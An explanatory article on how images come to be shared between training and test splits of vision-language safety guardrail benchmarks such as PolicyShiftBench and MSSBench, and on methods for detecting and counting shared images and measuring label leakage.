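# Image overlap between evaluation splits in safety benchmarks

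## What it means for two benchmark splits to share images

The same image can be acceptable under one content policy and not under another. The policy catalogue in *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a "Western Standard" policy that blocks only offensive hand gestures and a "Halal/Kosher Compliance" policy that blocks pork and alcohol. A hypothetical photograph of a dinner table with an open bottle of wine would pass the first policy and fail the second.

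A model that makes such decisions is called a guardrail. It takes an image and a policy, the written rule on which images to block and which to pass, and returns "block" or "pass". Platforms use guardrails to screen uploads and check generated images. Researchers test guardrails on benchmarks made up of records, each containing an image, a policy, and the correct label. The wine photograph gives two records, one labeled "pass" and one labeled "block".

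Some safety benchmarks use records with the same three parts, except that a user's request replaces the policy. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, give the example of a question about how to serve a dish, which is harmless next to a photograph of fresh food and harmful next to one of spoiled food.

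Developers divide records into a training split, which the model learns from, and a test split, which they hold back to evaluate it. Some benchmarks have two test splits, one with policies that also occur in training and one with held-out policies that do not. A guardrail that does well on familiar policies and badly on held-out ones has probably learned particular rules rather than how to read any rule it is given.

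That reading of the two scores assumes that the splits have nothing in common except possibly the policies. But these benchmarks deliberately reuse photographs, and the same one can appear in both splits. A shared image is one that occurs in both of the splits being compared, either exactly or as a near-copy. Splits are image-disjoint if they have no shared images.

### Four test conditions

A test record's image can be new or previously seen, and so can its policy. This gives four conditions, and a high score means something different in each.

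| Image | Policy | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | Recall, or at most a new pairing of a known picture with a known rule |
| Unseen | Seen | The model applies rules it knows to new pictures |
| Seen | Unseen | The model applies a new rule to pictures it knows |
| Unseen | Unseen | The model applies a new rule to new pictures |

A company that writes a new policy and points a guardrail at tomorrow's uploads needs the bottom row. The row above it is easy to mistake for it, because a score on "held-out policies" sounds like a score on new material generally. A guardrail has two jobs, to find what is in the picture and to compare that with the rule. If the wine photograph was in the training split, then training may already have taught the model that there is alcohol in it. A correct answer under a new rule is then decent evidence that the model can read the rule. It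 is weak evidence that the model would have noticed the bottle in a photograph it had never met. (Whether the old records also give away the answer itself is a further question, and depends on the labels.)

Calling an image "seen" also requires saying who saw it. When a test image also occurs in the training split, the model has learned from it. When an image occurs only in two test splits, the model has learned from neither copy. The developers may still have looked at scores on one test split when deciding which version of the model to keep, and that choice can affect scores on the other. Much less information about the images reaches the model this way than through training, so the two situations should be judged separately.

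### PolicyShiftBench and its 17 shared images

PolicyShiftBench, the test set that Song and colleagues built alongside their PolicyShiftGuard models, is a useful example because its counts are public and its overlap is small. It covers seven risk categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands and copyright, cultural and religious sensitivity, privacy, and text inside images. Each policy combines one category with one setting, such as a children's platform or a news archive, and the evaluation uses 28 policies.

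The labelling is automatic. Three vision-language models (models that take both pictures and text) answer yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows an alcoholic drink, a clearly visible face or a licence plate. A majority vote decides each answer, and a fixed rule converts the answers into a decision for each policy. Song and colleagues report 475,569 such answers over 8,973 images, with all three models agreeing on 97.5 percent.

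Each prompt gives the guardrail a bundle of seven policies, one per category. Write f(x, p) = 1 if policy p blocks image x, and 0 if it passes it. The label of image x under bundle B is then

y(x, B) = 1 if f(x, p) = 1 for at least one p in B, and 0 otherwise.

So the wine photograph passes under "Western Standard" only if the other six policies also allow it. A "Global Family Friendly" policy on regulated goods would allow the bottle, but a "Strict Wellness" policy in the same category would block it, and the whole record would become a "block" even if the cultural policy allows the image.

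There are two test splits. The Adaptive split uses policies that the models also meet in training, and the Shift split uses held-out ones.

| | Records | Images | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive split | 1,000 | 130 | 16 |
| Shift split | 1,000 | 152 | 12 |
| Whole test set | 2,000 | 265 | 28 |

The record and policy counts for the two splits add up to the test set's totals, but the image counts do not. The splits have 130 and 152 different images, which add up to 282, while the whole test set has only 265. The sum counts an image twice if it is in both splits, so the splits share 282 − 265 = 17 images. Song and colleagues report the same figure.

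None of the 17 shared images is a training image, since the same authors state that the 2,945 images in the training corpus do not overlap with those in either test split. In terms of the four conditions, both splits therefore test unseen images, the Adaptive split under seen policies and the Shift split under unseen ones. The 17 shared images do not change this with respect to the model's training on this corpus.

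Because they share images, the two test splits are not independent. The shared images make up 13 percent of the Adaptive images and 11 percent of the Shift images. Images across the whole test set have 7.55 records on average, and if the shared ones are typical of their splits, roughly 131 Adaptive records and 112 Shift records use them. The true numbers could be quite different, since some images have more records than others. The labels in both splits come from the same stored answers about each image, so if all three annotating models overlooked a wine bottle in a shared image, the mistake would corrupt labels in both splits.

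Shared images also make it easier to compare policies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, the larger of the two models, scores 86.3 percent accuracy on the Adaptive split and 69.9 percent on the Shift split. People who took the same test blind scored 88 and 90 percent, so the Shift split is not simply harder. The model's drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar policies alone, because the images change too, with 113 occurring only in the Adaptive split and 135 only in the Shift split. The mix of subjects also differs. Nudity accounts for 386 Adaptive records and 66 Shift records, while cultural and religious sensitivity accounts for 92 and 255. Only the 17 shared images stay the same while the policy family changes. A benchmark could reasonably use the same images in both splits by design, but it would then have to drop any claim that the two sets of images are separate.

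The benchmark's own paired measure, the Policy Shift Score (PSS), falls much less, from 73.8 to 70.4 for PolicyShiftGuard-7B. PSS pairs records that have the same image and risk category but different correct labels, and a pair counts only when the model gets both records right.

The "unseen" policies also vary in how closely they resemble old ones. "Halal/Kosher Compliance" is held out, yet the Adaptive split has a "Global Universal Safety" policy that blocks pork and alcohol along with beef, tattoos and several other things. A model trained on that broader policy has already learned to treat wine as a possible reason to block an image. Another held-out policy, meant for identity checks at a bank, is less familiar. It blocks every image that does not contain an identity document or a bank card, which reverses the usual logic of the privacy category. A good Shift score combines success on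 both kinds of policy.

### How two splits come to share images

The simplest route is to shuffle the rows. Ordinary tools for dividing a dataset treat each row as a separate item, and in these benchmarks a row is a record and not an image. Suppose an image has k records and each goes to the test side with probability p, independently of the rest. The image lands on both sides with probability

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

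If rows are split at random and a fifth of them are held back for testing, an image with two records has a 32 percent chance of appearing on both sides. With eight records and an even split, the chance is over 99 percent. PolicyShiftBench has between seven and eight records per image, so randomly dividing its rows into halves would have left almost every image on both sides. The 17 shared images out of 265 are far too few for a random row split, so they must have another origin.

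Zhang and colleagues describe another kind of row-tracking error. One list of split assignments had an entry for every sample, and another had an entry for every comparison between two samples. Several scripts matched the per-sample list to the comparisons. The lists had different lengths, but the software cut the longer one short without warning, and every comparison after the first got the wrong assignment. This was a misalignment rather than a row-level split, but it shows how easily such errors go unnoticed. A second, independently written implementation exposed the bug by giving different results, and correcting the tables reversed a central conclusion of the study.

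Splits can also share images because the records were deliberately divided by something other than the image. Zhang and colleagues ran one version of their experiments on a request-grouped split. They used a hash function to turn the text of each prompt into a number, with identical text always giving the same number, and used that number to assign the record to training, calibration or test in proportions of 60, 20 and 20. This keeps all records with the same wording together, so a model can't score well just by recognising a prompt. But the assignment ignores the image, so two different questions about one photograph can easily end up in different splits.

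How much image overlap a request-grouped split produces depends on how often the benchmark repeats images across requests. MSSBench, a set of requests whose safety depends on the scene, has 1,200 records over 578 images, and every image appears with more than one request. When the records are split by request, 702 of them (58.5 percent) share an image with a record on the other side of the boundary between training data and the rest. That count must include training records, because only 476 records fall outside the training data. VSCBench, a similar benchmark, has 1,788 records over 1,751 images, and only 29 images appear with more than one request. The same procedure produced 2.0 percent overlap there.

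PolicyShiftBench defines its test splits by policy, with 16 policies in one and 12 in the other, and the choice of images follows from the policies. The splits probably also share images because useful ones are scarce. Song and colleagues prioritize boundary cases, which are images whose label flips when the policy changes in one category. A photograph of a hillside is not a boundary case in the Adaptive split, because it passes under all 16 policies. The wine photograph is a boundary case in both families. In the Adaptive family, it passes under "Western Standard" and fails under "Global Universal Safety". In the Shift family, it fails under "Halal/Kosher Compliance" and passes under the policy for Hindu communities, which blocks beef but not alcohol. Searching for boundary cases in each family separately will therefore turn up some of the same images. That would account for a small overlap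 such as 17 images, but this is an inference from the sampling rule and the counts, and Song and colleagues do not give it as the cause.

Overlap can also come from records deliberately built in pairs around one image. Zhang and colleagues took 198 photographs from MOSSBench and gave each one a benign and a harmful prompt, for 396 records. The two records in a pair share an image file but have different prompts, so a split by prompt text can put the same image on both sides. Zhang and colleagues treat the request-grouped results as a diagnostic for leakage and base their main findings on splits that keep the pairs together. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) describes the same structure in two other benchmarks, ASIMOV and HoliSafe, which contain a safe and an unsafe case built on one image. Splitting those benchmarks by row or by request carries the same risk.

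Image overlap is harder to notice when the images have been edited. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeEditBench, in which an image-editing model makes each unsafe picture safe by changing as little as possible, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. Each picture has five labels, one for each of five policies that range from very permissive to very strict. SafeEditBench is an evaluation set, and Piao and colleagues do not put the two versions of a picture in different splits. But a developer who split it by file, for example to tune a threshold on one half, would have near-copies in both halves under different file names.

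Finally, two datasets can overlap because they draw on the same collection. SafeEditBench comes from the test set of LlavaGuard, an earlier guardrail project, and Piao and colleagues train their own guardrail with reinforcement learning on LlavaGuard's training set. This doesn't show that the benchmark and the training data share images, but their separation depends on how carefully the LlavaGuard team made its original split, and any mistakes in that split carry over to later work that uses it. Borrowing of this kind is common. For example, *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes some of its images from existing datasets and generates others, so a model trained on one of the source datasets could be tested on images that were in its training data.

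### Other things that go by the name of leakage

Zhang and colleagues call the reuse of images between training and test "shared-image leakage". "Leakage" also has several related meanings, and it helps to distinguish them because their remedies differ.

Two splits share an image when the same image appears in the inputs of both. Label leakage occurs when information about a test label reaches the model, or the people who select the model, through other labelled records. A shared image can be a route for this information, but it isn't always. For example, if the wine photograph is labelled a pass in one split and a fail in the other, knowing the first label is a poor guide to the second.

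Test data in pretraining is a separate problem. A vision-language model learns from a vast collection of images and text before it is fine-tuned into a guardrail. If that collection contains the benchmark's images, or worse, its answers, rearranging the benchmark's splits will not help. PolicyShiftGuard is fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL. Its 2,945 fine-tuning images are separate from the test images, but the test images may still have been in Qwen2.5-VL's earlier training data.

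"Visual leakage", a term from VLSBench's subtitle, is a property of a single record. Hu and colleagues use it for prompts that reveal what the image shows, as when a picture of gambling comes with a question about an online gambling site. Their definition uses a judge model J, which labels a prompt T and an image I as safe or unsafe. An unsafe record has visual leakage if J(T, I) = J(T), meaning that the label is the same without the image. They tested four existing datasets using a version of Llama Guard as the judge. On one of them, VLSafe, it labeled 91.35 percent of records harmful with the image, and 91.08 percent harmful both with and without it. The gap between these two figures was under one percentage point on all four datasets. A model can do well on such records without using the image, even if no image in the benchmark is repeated.

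Barrios and Barrios add a case in which image size can be used to predict the correct label. In the chat portion of MSSBench, unsafe images tend to be larger than safe ones, and the rule "unsafe if the longest side exceeds 640 pixels" labels 82.3 percent of cases correctly. Applying this rule doesn't require having seen any of the images before. When Barrios and Barrios chose the cut-off using half of the benchmark's groups and tested it on the other half, its accuracy was also 82.3 percent.

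## How to find the images that two splits share

The same subtraction that revealed the 17 shared images in PolicyShiftBench shows that the two training stages share none. The first stage uses 1,703 images and the second uses 1,242, which add up to the 2,945 that Song and colleagues report for the training corpus.

Subtraction only works if the developers publish a combined count, and the result depends on what they counted as one image. If they counted files, a photograph and a smaller copy of it count as two images, so the overlap comes out too low. A more reliable method is to list every image file in each split, match the exact copies, match the near-copies, inspect the matches, join them into groups, and count.

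### Listing the files and matching exact copies

The list of records to compare should have one row for each record in the training data and the test splits, with its identifier, split and image location. File names can't identify the images, because two datasets may both contain an "image_001.jpg" and one photograph may have several names.

A cryptographic hash identifies a file more reliably than its name does. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file's bytes into a 256-bit number called a digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Identical files always have the same digest. Changing a single bit produces a completely different digest, and no one is known to have found two different files with the same one. Sorting the list by digest therefore puts all exact copies next to each other.

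Zhang and colleagues use SHA-256 digests to check that the benign and harmful prompts in each of their 198 pairs have the same photograph. They also assign images to training, calibration and test by digest to make image-disjoint splits. An exact test works well for checking the pairs, but for the splits it guarantees only that identical files stay together. A resized copy has a different digest from the original, so with proportions of 60, 20 and 20 percent, the two land in different splits 56 percent of the time.

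Resizing an image changes its hash because it replaces the pixels. Saving the image again as a JPEG usually changes the pixel values slightly, too little for a viewer to see but enough to change the hash. Even deleting the camera information stored in a file changes its bytes, although the picture stays the same.

Hashing the decoded pixels solves the last of these problems. A script opens each file, applies any rotation stored with it, converts the colours to a common format, and hashes the resulting pixel values together with the image's width and height. Copies then match if they differ only in metadata or in which lossless format they use, such as PNG or BMP, but resized and recompressed copies still don't match. The script should use the same decoding software throughout, because two JPEG decoders can return slightly different pixels for the same file.

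Song and colleagues recommend that, where a licence forbids redistributing the raw images, a release should provide metadata and instructions for reconstructing them. Two teams that follow such instructions to rebuild a dataset from links may download the same picture at different sizes and get different digests.

Exact matching can also produce false matches. Some websites return a grey "image unavailable" picture when a download fails, so the failed records all have the same digest. Any digest that recurs unusually often is worth checking before it is counted.

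### Matching near-copies with perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short code that changes little when the picture changes little. The difference hash is one of the simplest. It shrinks the image to a small grey grid and compares each cell with the one to its right, writing 1 if the right-hand cell is brighter and 0 otherwise. A row of nine cells gives eight bits, as in these invented examples:

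| Image | Grey values in one row | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52, 60, 58, 71, 90, 88, 40, 43, 39 | 10110010 |
| Recompressed copy | 53, 61, 58, 70, 88, 89, 41, 42, 39 | 10111010 |
| Different photograph | 20, 35, 50, 44, 61, 57, 72, 66, 30 | 11010100 |

The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions where they differ. The copy differs from the original only in the fifth position, so its distance is 1. The other photograph differs in the second, third, sixth and seventh positions, so its distance is 4. Eight such rows make a 64-bit code, and two unrelated codes would differ in about 32 positions if each bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1. The user chooses a cutoff and treats any pair whose distance is at or below it as a possible match.

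A better-known method, pHash, uses broad patterns of light and dark across the image instead of neighbouring cells. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) notes that the developers of OpenCLIP used pHash to compare LAION-400M, a training set of about 400 million web images, with the datasets they tested on, and estimated an overlap of 1 to 5 percent.

Perceptual hashes usually still match an image after resizing or recompression, but they often miss crops, rotations and mirror images, which move the light and dark areas. Their false matches are mostly different pictures with the same layout. Two identity cards photographed on a white desk can have nearly the same hash, and so can two screenshots from the same app. Safety benchmarks contain many such images because privacy policies cover cards and documents, and text policies cover words inside pictures.

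### Matching near-copies with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for an image, with similar images getting similar lists. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, is a popular source. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each image in one split, a nearest-neighbour search finds the images in the other split with the highest cosine. Small datasets allow a direct comparison of every pair, while large ones need an index that speeds up the search.

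Ramos and colleagues tested three networks on Flickr30k, a collection of 31,783 photographs. They altered 5,000 of the photographs and checked whether each one's nearest neighbour in the collection was the original. All three networks found every unaltered photograph. CLIP did well on crops, horizontal flips, added noise and reduced size. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, was the most robust to colour changes but did worse on crops and geometric changes. Ramos and colleagues chose CLIP partly because crops and geometric changes were the alterations they saw most often in duplicated dataset images, and partly because LAION comes with CLIP embeddings already computed.

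They also published cutoffs with error rates for CLIP's ViT-B/32 version:

| Cosine cutoff | Unaltered copies found | Altered copies found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100% | 8% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 100% | 16% | at most 2.08 × 10⁻⁷ |

The third column shows that even the looser cutoff misses 84 percent of altered copies. But the test alterations include colour inversion, upside-down images and rotations of 135 degrees, which few people apply when they reuse a photograph, so the cutoff probably misses a smaller share of copies that were simply resized. Ramos and colleagues chose to accept missed copies to keep false matches very rare, and they describe their overlap estimates as conservative.

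The low recall comes more from the cutoff than from the embeddings, since an altered copy scored higher than a random wrong image about 98 percent of the time. This suggests ranking the candidates and checking the top few, whether or not they pass a published cutoff. For PolicyShiftBench, taking the three nearest Shift images for each of the 130 Adaptive images would give 390 pairs, which one person could check in a few hours.

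The expected number of false matches depends on the number of comparisons. The Flickr30k test had about 159 million wrong pairs, so a false-positive rate of 2.08 × 10⁻⁷ means about 33 false matches. The two PolicyShiftBench splits make only 130 × 152 = 19,760 pairs, for which the same rate gives an expected 0.004 false matches. Comparing 5,000 test images with all 407 million LAION images in the study would produce more than 400,000. These rates come from everyday photographs, though. A safety benchmark may have dozens of pictures of wine bottles or handguns, and embeddings tend to place different photographs of the same kind of object close together.

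Near-copies are common enough to be worth searching for. Across 20 splits from seven well-known image datasets, Ramos and colleagues found that identical images usually made up less than 3 percent of a test split, while near-identical ones reached 7 percent. They counted images as identical if their cosine similarity was at least 0.98, so these can include some files with different digests. Every dataset they analysed had some overlap between its training and test splits.

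### Setting a cutoff from hand-labelled pairs

A published cutoff is a reasonable starting point, but the right value depends on the images and on what happens to the matches afterwards. Researchers can find it by labeling a sample of candidate pairs by hand and calculating precision (the share of pairs above the cutoff that are true matches) and recall (the share of all true matches that lie above the cutoff).

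If a search with a loose cutoff of 0.80 returns 10,000 candidate pairs from two large splits, a reviewer can label 100 random pairs from each of three score bands instead of checking them all.

| Cosine | Pairs in band | True matches in sample of 100 | Estimated true matches in band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 500 | 96 | 480 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,500 | 30 | 450 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 8,000 | 2 | 160 |

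An estimated 1,090 pairs are true matches. A cutoff of 0.95 keeps 500 pairs, of which 480 are true matches, for a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 44 percent. Lowering the cutoff to 0.90 keeps 2,000 pairs, of which 930 are true matches. Precision drops to 46.5 percent and recall rises to 85 percent.

The reviewer has to scale each band's result up to the size of the band. Pooling the 300 labelled pairs without scaling would give a cutoff of 0.90 a recall of 98 percent (126 of 128 true matches). That is far too high, because the sample contains one in five pairs from the top band but only one in eighty from the bottom band.

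The bottom band also causes most of the uncertainty, so further labelling should start there. With 2 matches in a sample of 100, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent, or roughly 20 to 560 matches in the band. Recall at 0.90 could therefore range from about 62 to 98 percent, even if the other two estimates are exact.

All these recall figures exclude true matches below 0.80, which the search never returned. A reviewer can check for such misses by resizing, cropping and recompressing a few hundred images from the dataset, planting these copies, and counting how many the search finds. Ramos and colleagues did this in their experiment, but a benchmark developer can choose milder alterations that resemble the ones in their own sources.

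A low cutoff is usually better if a person will look at every match, because rejecting a false match takes a few seconds, while a missed copy stays in the test. Precision matters more when a script will delete matches without review, since false matches then remove good test images.

### Inspecting the matches and separating edited pairs

The reviewer should see the two matched images side by side at full size, since a thumbnail can hide the detail that decides the label. The material may be unpleasant. In their human audit, Song and colleagues warned annotators about sensitive images and let them skip examples. A skipped pair should go to another reviewer or remain marked as unresolved, because treating it as a non-match would lower the count.

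Some of the pairs will be edited pairs, which show the same scene with a small but important difference. If someone replaces the bottle in the wine photograph with a jug of water, the two pictures remain close under most matching methods, but only the original violates a policy against alcohol. Knowing the label of one could lead a model to the wrong answer on the other.

SafeEditBench consists of such pairs, which Piao and colleagues made with Nano Banana, Google's image-editing model, from unsafe images in nine categories of harm.

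But an edit doesn't necessarily change the label. Under the most permissive of the benchmark's five policies, every image is safe before and after editing. Under the strictest policy, 59 percent of the images are unsafe. Only half of the images in a set of pairs are originals, so at least 9 percent of the set must be edited images that are still unsafe. A pair can therefore have opposite labels under one policy and the same label under another.

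Edited pairs also occur without an editing model. The same meme may appear with many captions, and a text policy that blocks hate speech but allows advertising will treat those versions differently. A coarse perceptual hash can miss the caption change.

Subtracting one aligned image from the other helps a reviewer find such changes. Recompression leaves faint differences all over the picture, while a replaced object leaves a strong difference in one place. The reviewer can then label each match as the same picture, an edited pair, or different pictures. The first two both belong in the record of overlap, with separate counts. Edited pairs count as overlap because a model trained on one image has already been trained on the room, table and lighting that appear in the other.

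### Joining the matches into groups

Matching compares two images at a time, but one picture can have many copies. Suppose A and C are crops of the left and right sides of a full photograph, B. A and C each match B, but a direct comparison of A and C may find nothing in common. All three should still go into one group, because A and C both come from B.

A script can group matching images by treating each image as a point and each match as a line between two points. Each group is a connected component, which is a set of points joined by lines, directly or through other points, with no line leading outside the set. The script starts with every image in its own group, then goes through the matches and merges the two groups that each match connects.

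The script needs matches within each split as well as between splits. Suppose images A and B are in the Adaptive split and C is in the Shift split, and B matches both A and C, but A doesn't match C. A search that compares only across splits finds the match between B and C but misses the one between A and B. Anyone who then removes B because of the overlap will leave A, which contains part of the same photograph, in the test.

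Chains can also join unrelated images. One false match between a group of four images and a group of five produces a group of nine, and a loose cutoff can link dozens of memes or identity cards that share only a layout. Reviewers should check the largest groups first, starting with the lowest-scoring link in each, delete the links that fail inspection, and then rerun the grouping. They should mark the links they edit so that the overlap can be counted with and without them. The finished groups can later be used as the units for building new splits.

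### Counting images and records

The number of distinct pictures that the two splits have in common is the number of groups with at least one image in each split. This can differ from the number of affected files, since a group may contain two copies in the Adaptive split and one in the Shift split. A full count gives, for each split, the number of shared images and the number of records that use them, along with each figure as a percentage of the split's total.

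In PolicyShiftBench, 13.1 percent of the images in the Adaptive split and 11.2 percent of those in the Shift split also appear in the other split. The published totals are enough to calculate these percentages, but they only loosely limit how many records use the shared images. The number of records matters because scores are averages over records. Every image has at least one record in its split, so the shared images could account for anywhere from 17 to 887 of the 1,000 Adaptive records and from 17 to 865 of the 1,000 Shift records. The earlier estimates of 131 and 112 records assume that shared images have the same average number of records as the other images in their split.

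The images that two splits share may not have the average number of records. MMSafeAware, another benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' audit, has 1,452 records over 445 images, an average of 3.3 per image, but only 236 of those images appear with more than one request. If each of the other 209 has a single record, the 236 have 5.3 on average. Seventeen shared images could then account for 17 records if they all came from the 209, or about 90 if they all came from the 236.

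Published totals can also be inconsistent. Piao and colleagues say SafeEditBench has 128 images in one passage and 62 image pairs, or 124 images, in another. Five policies over 124 images would make 620 records, but Song and colleagues list 601 for the benchmark.

Song and colleagues have released the PolicyShiftBench splits, so anyone can replace the estimates with an exact count. This involves giving every row of the two test files a group number, keeping the groups that occur in both, and counting their rows in each file. Running the near-copy search first would also show whether 17 is the full number of shared images or only the number of exact matches.

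## When a shared image gives away a label

A shared image gives away a label only if the model, or the people who choose the model, have learned from the labels in the other split. If the wine photograph is in both test splits and nobody has trained or tuned on either, the guardrail judges the same photograph twice. Running a test doesn't change the model, so the first answer can't help with the second. The overlap does make the two scores less independent.

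### How labels reach a model

Training is the most direct way for a shared image to give away a label. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights until its answers match the labels, and a large model can memorize the answers for individual images. Even a probe, a small classifier fitted to a frozen model's internal states, can do this. Zhang and colleagues fitted one of their probes on 724 MSSBench records, while an internal state of an eight-billion-parameter model has several thousand numbers. When there are more numbers than records, a linear probe can easily fit the peculiarities of each image. PolicyShiftGuard's training images are separate from both test splits, so training on them can't give away the label of any of the 17 shared images.

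A prompt can also give away a label. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a guardrail the image it has to judge along with four labelled images, chosen by cosine similarity from a memory of synthetic images. With examples from a pool of 50 difficult cases, the guardrail missed 24.5 percent of unsafe images, down from 41.3 percent, so it clearly uses the examples. If the memory contained a test image, the search would rank that image first, and the prompt would show its label even if the guardrail had never trained on that image.

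Liu and colleagues take several precautions against leaking test labels through shared images. The seed images for their generator come from outside the 918 evaluation images, they freeze the memory before testing, and they use the evaluation labels only for scoring. The labels in the memory come from AI raters, so a near-copy of a test image would have the raters' label, which could differ from the benchmark's.

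Setting a threshold reveals much less about the labels. A guardrail that returns a score needs a cutoff above which it blocks, and developers choose the cutoff using labelled records. In one analysis, Zhang and colleagues moved probes from one benchmark to another and set each cutoff so that about 5 percent of the safe records would score above it. They then measured the false-positive rate on the same safe records and got 4.2 to 5.1 percent in all 16 configurations, a result they note the procedure more or less guarantees. But a single cutoff can't store the labels of individual images, and moving it doesn't change their ranking, so the AUROC stays the same.

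The last route is the choice of a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) or training settings. Picking one of eight checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about all the labels together, while 1,000 evenly balanced labels can hold up to 1,000 bits. Even so, Zhang and colleagues have a written rule to choose the layer to probe by its score on the training split, never on the calibration or test split.

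### Whether PolicyShiftGuard's settings came from the test splits

The implementation appendix in Song and colleagues' paper doesn't settle this. They used two sets of 100 examples, id_test_mini and ood_test_mini, to monitor supervised training. The Adaptive and Shift splits have the file names id_test and ood_test, so the two small sets are presumably samples of the test records. The appendix gives a fixed length for each training stage (four passes through the data for the first, one for the second) but no rule for choosing a checkpoint or the weights in the training objective.

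Song and colleagues' ablations, which change one part of the training recipe at a time, report scores on the full test splits. During the second training stage, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 88.3 to 86.3 percent on the Adaptive split and rose from 67.2 to 69.9 percent on the Shift split. A developer who chose the second-stage version because of these scores would have used the Shift labels directly, and the 17 shared images would hardly matter. The results don't show that Song and colleagues did this, and the gap between the two versions is small compared with the gap between their model and its competitors.

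The shared images would separately inflate the Shift score only if the developers had chosen a checkpoint using the Adaptive split alone, and the effect would be small. Suppose eight checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 86 percent. On 1,000 independent records, each score has a standard error of 1.1 points, and the best of eight independent scores would be about 1.6 points too high on average. If all the luck on shared images carried over to the Shift split, it would affect only the estimated 112 Shift records that use them, raising the Shift score by less than 0.2 points. Even if a checkpoint always got all of an image's records right or all of them wrong, the rise would be about half a point.

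### Measuring how much an image reveals about its label

When labels do reach the model, what they reveal depends on how consistent they are for each image. Conditional entropy, written H(Y | I), measures the uncertainty that remains about the label Y once the image I is known. Zhang and colleagues calculate it as

H(Y | I) = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · h(pᵢ), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here N is the number of records, nᵢ is the number that use image i, and pᵢ is the share of those that are unsafe or blocked. The function h is 0 when all the labels agree and 1 bit when they are evenly divided. (The term for a label that never occurs counts as zero.) An invented set of 12 records shows the calculation:

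| Image | Records | Block | Pass | h(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine on a table | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Kitchen knife | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.811 |
| Hillside | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Passport | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.811) / 12 = 0.60 bits. Half of the 12 labels are blocks, so the uncertainty without the image is 1 bit. Knowing the image removes about 0.4 bits.

The hillside and the passport both contribute zero to H(Y | I), but only the hillside's zero is informative, because it has three records and all of them passed. The passport has just one record, so its labels can't differ. Leaving it out raises the result to 0.66 bits. An image with one record also can't be in two splits, so singletons lower H(Y | I) without creating any opportunity for leakage. The measure is more useful when computed only over images with several records, or better still, over those that occur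 in both splits.

Zhang and colleagues also audited VLGuard, another safety benchmark, which appears in the table below. The last column gives the score of a lookup table that stores each image's average label and is tested on the same records used to build it.

| Benchmark | Images | Images with several requests | H(Y \| I) in bits | AUROC of the stored labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench | 578 | 578 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
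| VSCBench | 1,751 | 29 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| MMSafeAware | 445 | 236 | 0.045 | 0.999 |
| VLGuard | 999 | 557 | 0.716 | 0.721 |
| MOSSBench pairs | 198 | 198 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

No image in MSSBench or VSCBench has more than one label, but for different reasons. Every MSSBench image comes with several requests, and its label is the same for all of them. All but 29 VSCBench images come with only one request, so their labels cannot vary.

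A high H(Y | I) doesn't rule out leakage either. If every image has exactly one safe and one unsafe record, the image alone doesn't help predict a record's label, but anyone who knows the label of one record can infer the label of the other.

### When the label stays the same

Each of the 300 chat cases in MSSBench has a safe image, an unsafe image and two versions of the same request. Pairing each image with each version gives four records per case, or 1,200 in total. The label depends only on which image is shown, so a model that learns an image's label from one record can label every other record with that image.

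Each request appears equally often with a safe image and an unsafe one, so the request alone doesn't predict the label. Grouping the split by request therefore stops a model from using memorised requests, which wouldn't help it here, but still lets it use memorised images, which are enough to get every answer right.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this without using a vision-language model. They built a table that maps each image file's length in bytes to its label. All 578 files have different lengths, so the length identifies the image. The table recovered held-out labels with an accuracy of 1.0000. After they re-encoded every image at 448 by 448 pixels, there were still 577 different lengths, and the accuracy was 0.9983, or two errors in 1,200 records.

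In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues say that no image in this test was in both the training and test folds. That can't be right, because a lookup table has no entry for a file length that was missing from its training data. They themselves add that dividing the records by request leaves image identity intact. The perfect score makes sense only if the test images were also in the training folds, in which case it measures the leak exactly.

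Removing shared images would defeat the byte-length table, but not the 640-pixel rule that Barrios and Barrios found, which also works on new images.

A guardrail can get the same advantage as the byte-length table by recognising the picture, without understanding the danger in the scene or reading the request. Zhang and colleagues found that their probes caught far fewer unsafe MSSBench records when they kept the images separate between splits.

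### When the label reverses

Overlap can also lower a score. In the 198 MOSSBench pairs that Zhang and colleagues built, a split by request can put a photograph's harmless record in the training set and its harmful one in the test set. A probe that has memorised the photograph as safe will then mislabel the harmful record.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the two models they studied, probes that memorised images had AUROCs of only 0.11 to 0.29 under the request-grouped split, where chance is 0.5. By a rough calculation, memorisation should produce about this result. The training split holds 60 percent of the records, so about 60 percent of test records have their partner in training. A perfect memoriser would rank these exactly the wrong way round and could only guess on the other 40 percent. It would correctly order two test records with opposite labels only when both are in that 40 percent, and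 then only half the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08.

An AUROC of 0.11 is far enough below 0.5 to be evidence that the labels leaked. Reversing the probe's scores would raise it to 0.89, and a developer who knew how the pairs were made could do that deliberately.

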